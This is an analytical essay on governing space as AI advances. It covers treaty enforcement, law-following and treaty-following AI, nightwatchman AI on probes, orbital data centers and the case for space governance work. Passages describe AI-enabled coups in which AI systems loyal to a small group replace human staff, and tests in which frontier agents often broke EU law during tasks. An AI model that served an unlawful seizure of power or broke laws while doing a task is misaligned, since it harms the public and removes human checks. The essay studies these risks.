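Intervention could also mean war, and Powell's reasoning suggests when. Suppose two powers are evenly matched today, but one will soon be strong enough to have a 95% chance of winning a war, and any war would destroy 10% of the prize they are fighting over. If the declining power fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 90%, or 45% of the original prize. If it waits, the rising power could expect 85.5% from a war and would accept nothing less, so the declining power would get at most 14.5%. Fighting now is better for the declining power unless war would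 destroy more than about 31% of the prize. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, which makes a deliberate attack less likely. Sabotage of launch sites or factories would destroy much less, and a treaty that made such sabotage look lawful could encourage it.

### Restraint at home

A leader that no longer fears other countries may still fear its own courts, voters and officials. In the example, a political penalty of 20 at home would raise the threshold from 72% to 83%. The penalty would have to be at least 41 to hold a leader with 95% of world power to the treaty.

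American law gives treaties too little protection to bind a United States made powerful by AI. Congress can override a treaty within the country by passing a later law. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's decision to end a defense treaty with Taiwan, and presidents have since withdrawn from several treaties without asking Congress. Voters might not object much to a breach that made them richer and took nothing from anyone on Earth.

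Officials and soldiers can refuse to carry out an unlawful order, and even a dictator needs many people to cooperate. AI could remove this check. Stefan Torges warns in work for Forethought that as AI replaces bureaucrats and soldiers, there might be "nobody left to refuse unlawful orders". In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could seize power even in an established democracy by replacing staff with AI systems loyal only to its leaders. So domestic restraint could disappear at about the same time as foreign pressure.

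### AI that refuses to break the law

Developers might be able to restore the check by building AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents, meaning systems as competent as human experts at computer-based work, to obey human laws. They take the idea from the law governing people who act for others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that human agents must still obey the law whatever their employers want, and that an AI agent would likewise refuse illegal actions that served its owner's interests. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them any official power.

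In *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe had earlier connected the idea to promises about the future. States and companies act only through agents, so their promises are worth little if those agents will not carry them out. He imagines two AI companies that agree to split their profits and follow common safety measures. One then builds an AI to maximize the value of its own shares, and the AI puts that company's assets beyond the other's reach. A company that foresees this will be reluctant to sign. O'Keefe suggests that such agreements might also be useful for space settlement.

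In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) extend the proposal to agreements between countries. Governments would choose a treaty and deploy agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate it. Before acting, an agent would use some computing time to check its plan for breaches and decide whether it was lawful. It could interpret the treaty under the ordinary international rules, or under special rules with a tribunal to settle disputes. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope this would reduce the need for intrusive monitoring and help ensure that promises to share AI's benefits remain enforceable after one country has pulled ahead. For space, it could mean that a government's own mining and launch systems would refuse to exceed its quota.

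*Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a weakness in this plan, which assumes that an AI can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. Current systems can't do this reliably enough. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes tests of leading models in realistic work settings where they could break EU law. The models complied 31% of the time on average. When the testers supplied the jurisdiction, the text of the law and worked examples of the breaches to avoid, the average rose to 44%, and the best model reached 70%.

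These tests relied on instructions, and training a model to obey a particular treaty might work much better. They also involved routine work rather than a government ordering a breach. Still, a 70% compliance rate would be far too low for a treaty. If ten agents each had an independent 70% chance of refusing an unlawful order, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would carry it out.

Better legal reasoning would not settle what the law requires. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful when AI systems do it at enormous speed or scale. Existing laws often do not account for this. For example, the rules might permit one robot to dig on an asteroid, but a billion robots doing the same could take everything. An agent also needs to know whom to obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how confident an AI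 should be before it refuses a president's order that may conflict with the Constitution, and suggest that developers settle such cases in advance.

The leading government can also replace the agents or leave the treaty. If it controls the training, it can train new agents that aren't bound by the treaty. It can also withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty lawfully, and agents that follow the law will help it do so. Treaty-following AI would restrain a dominant country only if other countries could inspect all its important systems and prevent it from replacing them. They would need to secure those rights while they still had bargaining power.

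### Treaty bots

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could go further and verifiably bind their automated armed forces to an agreement, or build an independent "treaty bot" to enforce it. Neither country would then have to trust the other's later intentions. Such an agreement could last indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it.

To make a country keep a treaty, a treaty bot would need real power over it. In the example, a leader with 95% of world power gains 45 by breaking the treaty, so the bot would need to be able to impose a loss at least that large. If the leader's factories could quickly build another army, the bot would have to control them, or at least be able to stop them, as well as bind the existing army. Few governments would hand over that much control, and one that already expected to win would have no reason to.

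The same technology can make threats more credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems that can make binding commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and could leave no way out of a crisis. For instance, a country might bind its forces to destroy any lunar base its rival builds, then demand that the rival stay away. If both countries did this, neither could back down.

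### Paying in advance

Countries could avoid relying on the winner's promises by transferring the shares before anyone wins. A country might give others stock in its space companies, or help them build their own launchers and factories. For AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly recommend spreading data centers and key parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

A dominant country could take back stock more easily than a working factory that another country controlled and defended. Stockholders depend on the courts of the country where the company operates to enforce their rights. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves held abroad, and a dominant country could freeze foreign holdings in an asteroid company just as easily.

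A single transfer may not preserve the balance for long. If the leader helps others until they have 30% of all space industry, but its own industry then doubles every year while theirs doubles every two years, their share falls to about 5% after six years. To prevent this, the leader would have to share the technology behind its growth and keep sharing improvements, which is another promise it could break. It might also fear that a rival would use the factories or launchers against it. Advance transfers therefore seem more realistic between allies than between the United States and China.

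### A nightwatchman for every star

Enforcement is even harder between star systems. In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), published by Forethought, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor note that if someone conquered a galaxy, neighboring galaxies could take millions of years to find out and prepare a response. Even then, each might prefer to strengthen its own defenses and let others do the fighting. They conclude that enforcement must be local and must prevent violations, because punishment would come too late.

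Their solution is the nightwatchman, the superintelligent AI that would travel on every probe and enforce a short universal code. To stay in control, it would keep a decisive strategic advantage inside the colony. It would monitor industrial growth and the creation of other superintelligences so that nobody could build anything capable of removing it. Settlers could also ask it to enforce contracts with people in other galaxies, who otherwise couldn't check whether the settlers had kept their side.

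The name "night-watchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. Delaney and Taylor credit the AI Futures Project's work on space governance with a brief earlier version of the idea. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a night-watchman AI for the period around the arrival of superintelligence, and mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had very similar ideas in 2022.

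Delaney and Taylor worry about lock-in and surveillance, as well as the risk that one bug could affect every colony. A code that is too hard to change could end moral and social progress, but one that is too easy to change would let rogue settlers get around it. Delaney and Taylor want the nightwatchmen to accept updates from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote. A nightwatchman might also have to monitor every large industrial facility in its star system, which some people would find incompatible with freedom or privacy. Delaney and Taylor would not trust any present government with such power.

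They suggest that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. The surveillance would then cover only a small fraction of all lives ever lived, but after it ended, nothing would prevent a colony from creating suffering.

The update system seems especially hard to get right. An update would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and colonies that received different updates at different times could end up enforcing different codes. Anyone who forged an update or controlled the authority that issued them might gain power over every colony.

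The nightwatchman also does not solve the commitment problem within the Solar System. If one country dominates the Solar System when the probes launch, it can write the code to suit itself or omit the nightwatchmen. To prevent this, several powers would have to agree on the design and inspect one another's probes before launch, and they could do that only if each were still strong enough to insist on it.

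### Keeping the words and changing the meaning

A powerful country can also comply with a rule in name while changing what it means. This has already begun with non-appropriation, since national mining laws and the Artemis Accords treat extraction as compatible with it.

Critics of the American position disagree about how clear the treaty is. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says that extraction implies ownership, and that the treaty unambiguously rules out appropriation "by means of use". Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, which argues that space should remain a commons, calls the wording ambiguous, but maintains that until recently the accepted reading was that the ban covered resources as well as land. Defenders of the American position often compare space with the high seas, which no country owns but where anyone may keep the fish they catch.

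The comparison works well for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but badly for an industry that can dismantle a planet. Armstrong and Sandberg's solar collectors would use half the mass of Mercury. If extracted material belongs to whoever digs it up, a company could own half the planet's mass without its government claiming any territory there.

The treaty's meaning can change without a formal amendment. Under the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties, members' later conduct counts as evidence of what the text means if it shows that they agree. China and Russia have not joined the Accords, so members do not yet agree. According to ChinaTalk's *Race for Space Law*, the United States has responded to setbacks at the UN by building norms and legal partnerships elsewhere, while China has turned to joint projects such as its lunar research station. If both countries mine the Moon, their conduct may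 settle the treaty's meaning before COPUOS does.

AI could speed this up by giving every government expert help in finding loopholes, a danger MacAskill and Moorhouse include under "super-strategy". Drafters could make loopholes harder to find by setting numerical limits. A limit of 1% of any asteroid's mass is harder to reinterpret than a ban on "appropriation", though a government could still argue about what counts as one asteroid.

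### Rules that bind only the scrupulous

Rules may also restrain only the governments least likely to cause trouble. The Stimson Center says that the Artemis Accords do not work "if only your friends stop at red lights". MacAskill and Moorhouse add that countries that ignore such rules can grow faster than those that follow them.

Suppose two countries start with equal power. One obeys a limit on space industry and doubles its power every fifteen months, while the other ignores the limit and doubles its power every twelve. After ten years, the country that ignored the limit has 80% of their combined power. In the earlier example, that is enough to make breaking the main treaty worthwhile as well. Releasing the country that obeyed from the limit would prevent this, but only if it discovered the cheating quickly.

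### Which balances of power leave room for rules

Early rules are most likely to hold if two or more powers remain close to equal. Each could punish a breach, and clear limits would help them avoid fights over particular sites or orbits. If there were only two powers, each would have to be willing to enforce the rules alone. A coalition could restrain a leader stronger than any one of the others if there were several, though coalitions are slower to act.

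The details of a treaty could matter most when the leader holds perhaps 60% to 75% of world power. Clear wording, sanctions agreed in advance and inspection rights might each decide whether the leader complies. Stone and colleagues consider a big but recoverable lead in space the most likely case. Such a lead could fall within this range for a while, particularly if the leader's rivals stayed strong on Earth, but fast growth would make that period short.

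Once one country has 95%, other countries can no longer enforce an equal division by ordinary means. A nuclear deterrent might still protect an equal division, as might domestic institutions or AI systems that the leader cannot replace. Otherwise, the weaker countries would have to accept much less. In the example, even a leader this strong would keep to a treaty that left the others 9% of the Solar System's resources, because taking that share would gain it no more than the expected penalty of 4. Even 9% of the Sun's output is nearly two trillion times as much energy as humanity uses today.

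## Do data centers in orbit escape national law?

Computing will probably test space law well before mining does. An *orbital data center* is a satellite or group of satellites that uses solar power for large-scale computing. Companies have launched a few small ones, and in November 2026 the United States licensed radio links for a network of up to a million satellites.

The state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so the fear among some writers that computers in orbit will be beyond the reach of any government is mostly mistaken. Such an escape would matter for AI as well as for space, since many plans for overseeing AI depend on knowing where the chips are. Governments would still lose some powers they use on Earth, such as inspecting a data center in person.

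### From one chip to a million satellites

The computers now in orbit are tiny. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, the American startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite in 2025 with a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Axiom Space, another American company, launched its first data center nodes in January 2026, according to LaRivee and Petit's *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (2026).

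On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio, to operate data centers in orbit. The FCC accepted the application for review on 4 February. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes up to a million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometers. SpaceX called the project a first step toward a civilization that can use the Sun's full power. At about the same time, SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

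SpaceX was more cautious with investors. In the prospectus for its June share sale, it said it expected to start deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028", according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. But it warned that the plans were unproven and might never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Via Satellite's *Space Is Coming for Silicon* (2026).

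In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to fly satellites carrying its own AI chips perhaps a kilometer or less apart, so that lasers can link them at high speed. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, also plans a constellation. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, counts nine companies on a list kept by the Secure World Foundation, five of them American. When the list of applicants was last in the news, on 25 November 2026, only SpaceX had FCC approval.

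The FCC's approval covers only backup radio links for controlling SpaceX's satellites, according to TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world*. SpaceX expects to send nearly all its data by laser, which the FCC does not license. The agency's power over the network therefore comes from radio links that SpaceX hopes to use rarely.

The FCC also barred SpaceX from deploying satellites above 600 kilometers until it files a final plan for limiting debris there, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). Báo Mới's *Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind triển khai một triệu trung tâm* (2026), a Vietnamese report, adds that SpaceX needs ground-station licenses before it connects the satellites to any station. The FCC put off deciding whether SpaceX may leave some dead satellites in space instead of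 bringing them into the atmosphere.

SpaceX asked for an exemption from deployment deadlines, but the FCC set four. The first satellite must be working by November 2033, a tenth of the network by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If SpaceX only just met the 2038 deadline, it would have to add half a million satellites in the next two years, or about 685 a day. It launched roughly 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025. Amazon opposed the application, calling it a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

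### Sunlight, heat and broken chips

Companies want to compute in orbit mainly because satellites that stay above the line between day and night get near-constant sunlight, so they also don't need large batteries. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, puts the figure at eight times.

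Critics most often object that a vacuum is a bad place to cool computers. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power radiated by each square meter of a surface as εσ*T*⁴, where *T* is its temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is 0.92 for the white paint that Parrack and Moorhouse assume. A flat panel radiates from both sides but absorbs about 137 watts per square meter from the Sun and Earth, so each square meter gets rid of

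2 × 0.92 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × *T*⁴ − 137 watts.

At 20°C (293 K), a square meter of radiator gets rid of 633 watts. According to 24 Канал's *Ілону Маску дозволили запустити на орбіту мільйон центрів обробки даних Starmind*, a Ukrainian report, each SpaceX satellite would have a 160-square-meter radiator and a computing load of 175 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak. Each square meter would therefore have to get rid of 1,094 watts on average, which requires a temperature of about 56°C, and 1,563 watts at peak, which requires about 84°C.

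Chips automatically slow down at around 83–85°C, and the coolant has to be cooler than the chips. Parrack and Moorhouse put the coolant's practical limit at 40–60°C. SpaceX's radiator therefore looks adequate for the average load but too small for long periods of peak load. If the 160-square-meter figure includes both sides of the panel, the radiator would run too hot even at the average load.

*Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, cites a calculation that one orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square meters) of radiators. At 20°C, they would shed about 126 megawatts of heat. The radiator area seems less outlandish when divided among 700 satellites of SpaceX's design, and the solar panels supplying that much power would cover more than twice the area.

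The weight of the radiators is a better reason for doubt. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. Parrack and Moorhouse think lighter materials and higher temperatures could raise this to between 175 and 360, but nobody has flown such radiators at the necessary scale. If launch cost $250 a kilogram and radiators did not improve, cooling would add more than $8 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt data center.

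Radiation seems manageable in low orbits. Google exposed one of its AI chips to about 20 times the dose expected over five years at 550 kilometers and found no permanent failures. However, the chip's memory began to malfunction at less than three times the five-year dose. The dose rises steeply at higher altitudes. Parrack and Moorhouse expect chips at 800 to 1,000 kilometers to degrade within a year or two even with shielding, and the highest band in SpaceX's license is at 967 to 1,002 kilometers.

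Repairs are a bigger problem. On Earth, a technician can replace a failed chip and keep using the building, power supply and cooling, but a chip that fails in orbit is not replaced. If 9% of chips fail each year, as Parrack and Moorhouse assume from experience on Earth, 38% will have failed after five years (1 − 0.91⁵). A commenter in the discussion of *Will we really put data centers in space* thought it generous to assume chips fail no faster in space.

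Sources disagree about what the satellites would be good for. Parrack and Moorhouse expect them to run finished AI models, because each request can be handled separately. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and current links between satellites are far too slow for that. According to NSDPI, training may come first because it can tolerate delays in communicating with the ground. But it would still need fast links between chips, so Parrack and Moorhouse have the better argument unless satellite clusters like Google's can provide them.

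### Why the cost estimates differ by so much

The table compares the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years. NSDPI's figures come from a model by Andrew McCalip and exclude the cost of chips. Parrack and Moorhouse include $25.6 billion for chips in every case.

| Estimate | Launch price per kg | In orbit | On Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack and Moorhouse, conservative | $250 | $48.2 billion | $37.6 billion |
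| Parrack and Moorhouse, median | $100 | $35.0 billion | $37.6 billion |
| Parrack and Moorhouse, optimistic | $50 | $30.3 billion | $37.6 billion |
| NSDPI, based on current Starlink satellites | $1,600 | $135.6 billion | $16.6 billion |
| NSDPI, ambitious improvements | $30 | $15.4 billion | $16.6 billion |

Much of the difference comes from launch prices. NSDPI assumes that launching on a fully reusable Starship would cost customers $1,600 a kilogram, while Parrack and Moorhouse give about $1,500 as today's price and expect full reuse to bring the cost below $100. NSDPI also assumes that the satellites are in sunlight only 60% of the time, which seems too low for the orbits companies want. But even at $1 a kilogram, its estimate for current satellites falls only to $58.9 billion, so cheaper launches would not be enough without lighter, cheaper satellites.

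By late November 2026 SpaceX had caught a Starship upper stage at its launch site, though the booster exploded. SpaceX still has to show that it can reuse upper stages quickly and cheaply. Existing approvals limit Starship to 145 launches a year, enough for only about half a gigawatt of computing, while the full network would need around 175 gigawatts.

Parrack and Moorhouse conclude that, without transformative AI, orbital data centers probably won't provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but could make up much of the computing capacity companies build later in the 2030s. BCG, a consultancy, thinks large-scale computing in orbit could be technically feasible in five to ten years but is unlikely to compete on cost. There is time to settle the law, though perhaps less than the FCC's 2033 deadline suggests.

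### Whose law applies

*In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026) treats the state of registry's jurisdiction under Article VIII as the first step in working out which licensing, security and data rules apply. A satellite registered in the United States does not come under Brazilian law when it passes over Brazil, because no country has sovereignty over orbit.

Owners could still weaken the system by registering their data centers in lenient countries. Shipowners can already do this with their vessels, and Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register a large part of the world's merchant fleet. Satellite owners have less choice, because under the Registration Convention, in force since 1976, only a *launching state* can register a space object. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. If several states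 qualify, they must agree on which one will register the object.

"Procures" is open to interpretation when a company in one country buys a launch from another country, and the convention is unclear about satellites sold after launch. But changing the registry does not release a company's home government from its duty under Article VI to authorize and supervise private activity in space. Governments with large markets can also require companies to use their registries. As Lupi and de Sá e Frade explain, the draft EU Space Act would let companies sell space-based data in the EU only if it came from objects in the EU's registry. SpaceX is an American company with American launch sites and an FCC license, so it will almost certainly register its satellites in the United States.

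Vishal Sharma is much more pessimistic in *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a commentary for JURIST. He warns of "Legal Ghost Ships", powerful computers that no audit or subpoena can reach. He points out that a court cannot seize a server in orbit, and that the state responsible for a satellite has no treaty duty to enforce another country's privacy laws.

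Both points are correct, but they don't put orbital data centers outside the law. Courts usually give orders to people and companies, so American courts can give orders to SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas. Since 2018, American law has required service providers that receive a valid warrant to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. An Indian regulator would need American help to enforce an order against a satellite that SpaceX operates, as it already does for a server in Virginia.

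Countries could do less on their own if data centers moved to orbit. India can require companies to keep certain data on Indian soil, where its police can reach the server. It could not do the same in orbit unless it registered satellites of its own.

Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026) proposes a clearer rule, under which governments would treat a satellite licensed in the United States as American soil for data privacy and export control. Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data enters and leaves. To qualify, operators would have to use cryptographic checks to prove that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Joseph Yaffe, who wrote the article, is a senior executive at Aetherflux, which plans to compute in orbit and would benefit from the rule.

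Yaffe's rule would settle whether data counts as exported when a satellite passes over another country. But it goes too far by making data in orbit subject only to the flag state. On Earth, the EU's data protection law can apply to an American company that serves people in Europe, even if its servers are in Virginia. Under Yaffe's rule, the same company could have fewer obligations for a server in orbit than for one in Virginia. Governments could adopt the part about overflight and keep applying the laws that protect their residents to data in orbit.

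European law also restricts sending personal data outside the EU, and Lupi and de Sá e Frade think it is uncertain whether processing on a foreign satellite counts as a transfer. If it does, companies may need safeguards that are hard to apply to automatic processing in orbit. The Liability Convention makes launching states pay for physical damage caused by space objects, but it was not written for data breaches or lost service, so customers would have to rely on their contracts for compensation.

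Some gaps come from national law rather than the treaties. A country can have jurisdiction over a satellite without having extended a particular statute to it. In 1990 Congress passed a law to apply American patent law to inventions made or used on space objects under US jurisdiction, and it could do the same with privacy or AI safety laws.

The FCC, however, is moving away from applying environmental law to operations in space. According to Morgan Lewis' *For Orbital Data Centers, NEPA Could Be the Next Frontier*, it proposed in 2025 to exempt these operations from environmental review on the grounds that they take place entirely outside US jurisdiction. In July 2026, petitioners asked the FCC to review the combined effects of orbital data centers before approving any. When it approved SpaceX's application, it held that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside the agency's own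 jurisdiction. Astronomers had no other licensing agency to turn to, though no treaty prevents the United States from creating one.

### What stays on the ground

Governments can still act on everything a data center in orbit needs from Earth.

| On Earth | What a government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets and launch sites | Refuse a launch license or attach conditions | Much less useful after launch |
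| Radio links and ground stations | License them, restrict them or shut them down | Other countries control the stations on their territory |
| Chip supply and satellite assembly | Control exports and inspect hardware | Must happen before launch |
| Owners, managers and engineers | Demand records, impose fines, prosecute | Requires people or assets within reach |
| Customers | Apply privacy and AI law to services sold locally | Evidence may be abroad |

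For SpaceX, most of these are in the United States. American launch law also covers US citizens who launch from other countries, so SpaceX would still need a license if it moved its launch site abroad. The federal government would therefore have at least as much formal power over SpaceX's satellites as over a data center in Texas, which state and local officials also regulate.

American agencies might not use that power well. Tokos points out that the FCC handles radio, the Federal Aviation Administration handles launches and several other agencies have smaller roles, but they coordinate too little. She recommends a joint task force. None of these agencies has the specific job of overseeing what AI companies compute in orbit.

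Foreign ownership raises a different concern. LaRivee and Petit report that investors from the Gulf states bought an estimated $15–17 billion of SpaceX shares in the 2026 sale. The shares do not give those states jurisdiction or control over data, but LaRivee and Petit want the US government to extend its national security reviews of foreign investment to space companies and their data partnerships.

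### Overseeing chips that nobody can visit

Some proposals for governing AI would have inspectors monitor advanced chips, somewhat as they monitor uranium for arms control. These chips come from few factories and use a lot of power, so inspectors could count them, find the large clusters and check what companies use them for. Putting the chips in orbit makes it easier to count them and find the clusters, but harder to check what they are used for.

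An operator cannot hide a satellite's location for long, and in July 2026 the FCC (2026) adopted a rule requiring operators to share data that helps others track their satellites. A satellite's solar panels limit how much computing it can do. At the power density of SpaceX's Starlink V3 panels, a 175-kilowatt satellite would need about 900 square meters of them. If each chip and its supporting equipment drew 1.4 kilowatts, the satellite could run about 125 chips, and matching a cluster of 100,000 chips would take 800 satellites. Observers in other countries could estimate a satellite's computing capacity this way without the operator's permission. Capacity is harder to estimate from the outside for a data center on Earth, which can look much like a warehouse.

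Chips in orbit would also be harder to smuggle. If inspectors recorded every chip before launch, their list would stay accurate, apart from failures, because nobody could remove the chips and sell them. On Earth, someone can remove a chip from a data center the day after an inspection.

Launch would probably be inspectors' last chance to see an orbital data center's hardware, because the Outer Space Treaty's visiting rights don't extend to satellites. Another country could fly a camera close to a satellite, but could not lawfully board or seize it without the consent of the country that registered it. It also could not tell from outside whether the chips were training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

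To find that out, regulators would need the company's records, staff and ground systems, as they often would on Earth. Sharma proposes building monitoring software into the hardware so that regulators could verify compliance remotely. Yaffe would accept something similar in exchange for legal protection, though his checks would show only whether anyone had tampered with the satellite. The two disagree about almost everything else, so their agreement on this point makes such a condition look achievable. A government would have to impose the condition before launch, while it could still refuse permission, and other countries would have to trust the design.

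Putting data centers in orbit might change little for an agreement between the United States and China. Each would have jurisdiction over its own satellites, as it does over data centers on its own land, and neither could force the other to open them to inspection. If they agreed to inspections, they could let inspectors visit launch sites too. Countries without advanced chips or launchers would have much less influence, since they could regulate only local ground stations, companies and sales.

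### Filling an orbit without claiming it

SpaceX's plans also raise the question of whether a company can take over part of space without anyone claiming to own it, even though Article II bans appropriation by use or occupation. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* argues that a few corporations are capturing a limited resource that belongs to everyone, and that the best orbits will be crowded by the time poorer countries can launch their own satellites. It calls for a moratorium on large orbital data centers until countries agree on rules.

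SpaceX (2026) told the FCC that it seeks "no exclusive use of any spectrum or orbital resources". The license supports that position, since SpaceX must not interfere with other operators' signals and cannot demand protection for its own. The data center satellites would also wear out in about five years if they lasted as long as Starlink's. Legally, this looks much more like heavy use of orbit than a claim to own part of it.

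Satellites can still keep others out of an orbit by crowding it. A million satellites spread evenly between altitudes of 500 and 1,002 kilometers would each have a cube of space about 68 kilometers on a side, which a satellite crosses in nine seconds. In practice they would be closer together, because the network would concentrate in a few bands. Starlink satellites each make 35 to 40 maneuvers a year to avoid collisions. At that rate, a million satellites would make more than one every second, and a newcomer would have to coordinate with SpaceX's software to fly among them safely.

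Parrack and Moorhouse think better traffic management could probably handle the crowding. Stone and colleagues estimate a cost premium of 5–7%, which also suggests that a rich rival would not be shut out, though a university in Kenya that wanted to fly one weather satellite might be.

The FCC's deadlines could make the problem worse. They stop a company from reserving radio frequencies it never uses, but they also give it a reason to fill its orbits quickly. Once the satellites are up, SpaceX could keep replacing them for as long as the FCC renewed its license. Countries have done much the same for decades to hold places in the more distant orbit used by television satellites, without calling those places territory.

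Other governments do not have to accept this reading of Article II. They could object now, or propose a limit on the share of any orbital band that one country's satellites may occupy. If they say nothing while the network grows, a future mining company could cite their silence to defend filling a sunlit lunar ridge with solar panels and replacing each panel as it wears out.

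## Is this a better use of effort than other work on AI?

Space governance needs people to draft limits on crowded orbits or on probes to other stars, and to persuade officials to adopt them. Many of the people willing to do this could work on making AI safe instead. Most writers who compare the two belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited time and money. They usually start from a method that 80,000 Hours helped to develop.

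### How the comparison works

80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, splits the good that one more person would do into three factors. *Scale* is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. *Solvability*, or tractability, is the share of the problem they would solve by doubling their effort. *Neglectedness* is how much one more person adds to the existing effort, as a percentage. *Against neglectedness*, an essay arguing that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight, contains the same factors as fractions:

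(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The percentages cancel, which leaves the good done per extra person. Suppose solving a problem is worth 1,000 units of good and doubling the effort would solve 1% of it. If three people work on the problem, a fourth raises the effort by a third and does about 3.3 units of good (1,000 × 0.01 × 1/3). If 1,000 people already work on it, one more person does 0.01 units.

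The amount of effort already going into a problem matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last. But it adds that neglect is a good sign only if others have ignored the problem for bad reasons. If they looked and found nothing useful to do, the neglect suggests that more work would also achieve little.

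### The ratings and the head counts

Baumann argued in 2020 that long-term space governance did well on importance, neglectedness and tractability, though he was more confident about some of these than others. He thought it was clearly important because nearly all resources lie beyond Earth and outcomes could range from wide cooperation to war on a cosmic scale. He knew of nobody working systematically on the long-term questions. He could list methods for making progress (research, shaping expert opinion, lobbying) but had no good sense of whether they would work on rival space powers. He did not claim that the field mattered more than AI, and he did not think many people should make a career of it.

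80,000 Hours once called space governance a "potential highest priority area", meaning it might rank among the top problems after more study. It now rates the field "sometimes recommended" because it knows of fewer promising openings there than in its top problems. It considers research on debris and arms control feasible, but thinks it would usually be hard to change what governments and companies decide.

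80,000 Hours now lists space governance on its website under "emerging priorities", alongside the moral status of digital minds and the gradual loss of human control to AI. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) describes these as more speculative issues that could become critical as AI develops. On the main list, they come just after loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics, and ahead of global health and climate change, though 80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that the order is wrong in some ways. The organisation has focused on the transition to advanced AI since April 2025, which probably favours space governance because its urgency depends on AI.

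When Moorhouse wrote the profile, 400 to 500 people seemed to be working directly on space governance. Fewer than five were researching it with the far future in mind, perhaps the equivalent of one full-time job. In more recent forum comments, Jordan Stone says that lists of such people usually have 10 to 15 names, and estimates that they do the work of about three full-time staff. He is about 90% sure that he knows all of them.

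By comparison, about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, and 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 work on reducing AI risks of all kinds. The percentage increase in effort from adding one person would therefore be about 330 times as large for long-term space governance as for AI alignment. 80,000 Hours would probably put this ratio at about 100, because it assumes that even an obscure problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

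These ratios depend on who counts as working in the field. Counting all 400 to 500 people makes space governance look about 150 times more crowded than counting three. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better, and that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. An advocate who cites the figure of three can't also count the benefits of preventing an arms race in orbit, since hundreds of others already work on that.

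Funding is harder to count, partly because the main group working on the subject also does other research. Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition*, an appeal for funding, lists space governance among several areas to explore. Stone (2025), in *Space Governance is not a cause area*, recalls that the subject was briefly fashionable among effective altruists and then faded. One reason was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had supported the Space Futures Initiative, a group researching the long-term future in space. Many of the people involved moved to AI safety or to preventing suffering on a vast scale.

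The field may now be growing again. In *JordanStone's quick takes*, Stone announces that he and Chase Hamilton, a space lawyer, are setting up a separate organization to work on long-term space governance. Forethought is supporting them, but Stone expects Forethought to do less space research of its own now that a six-month project has ended. The total amount of work in the field may therefore grow by less than the new organization adds.

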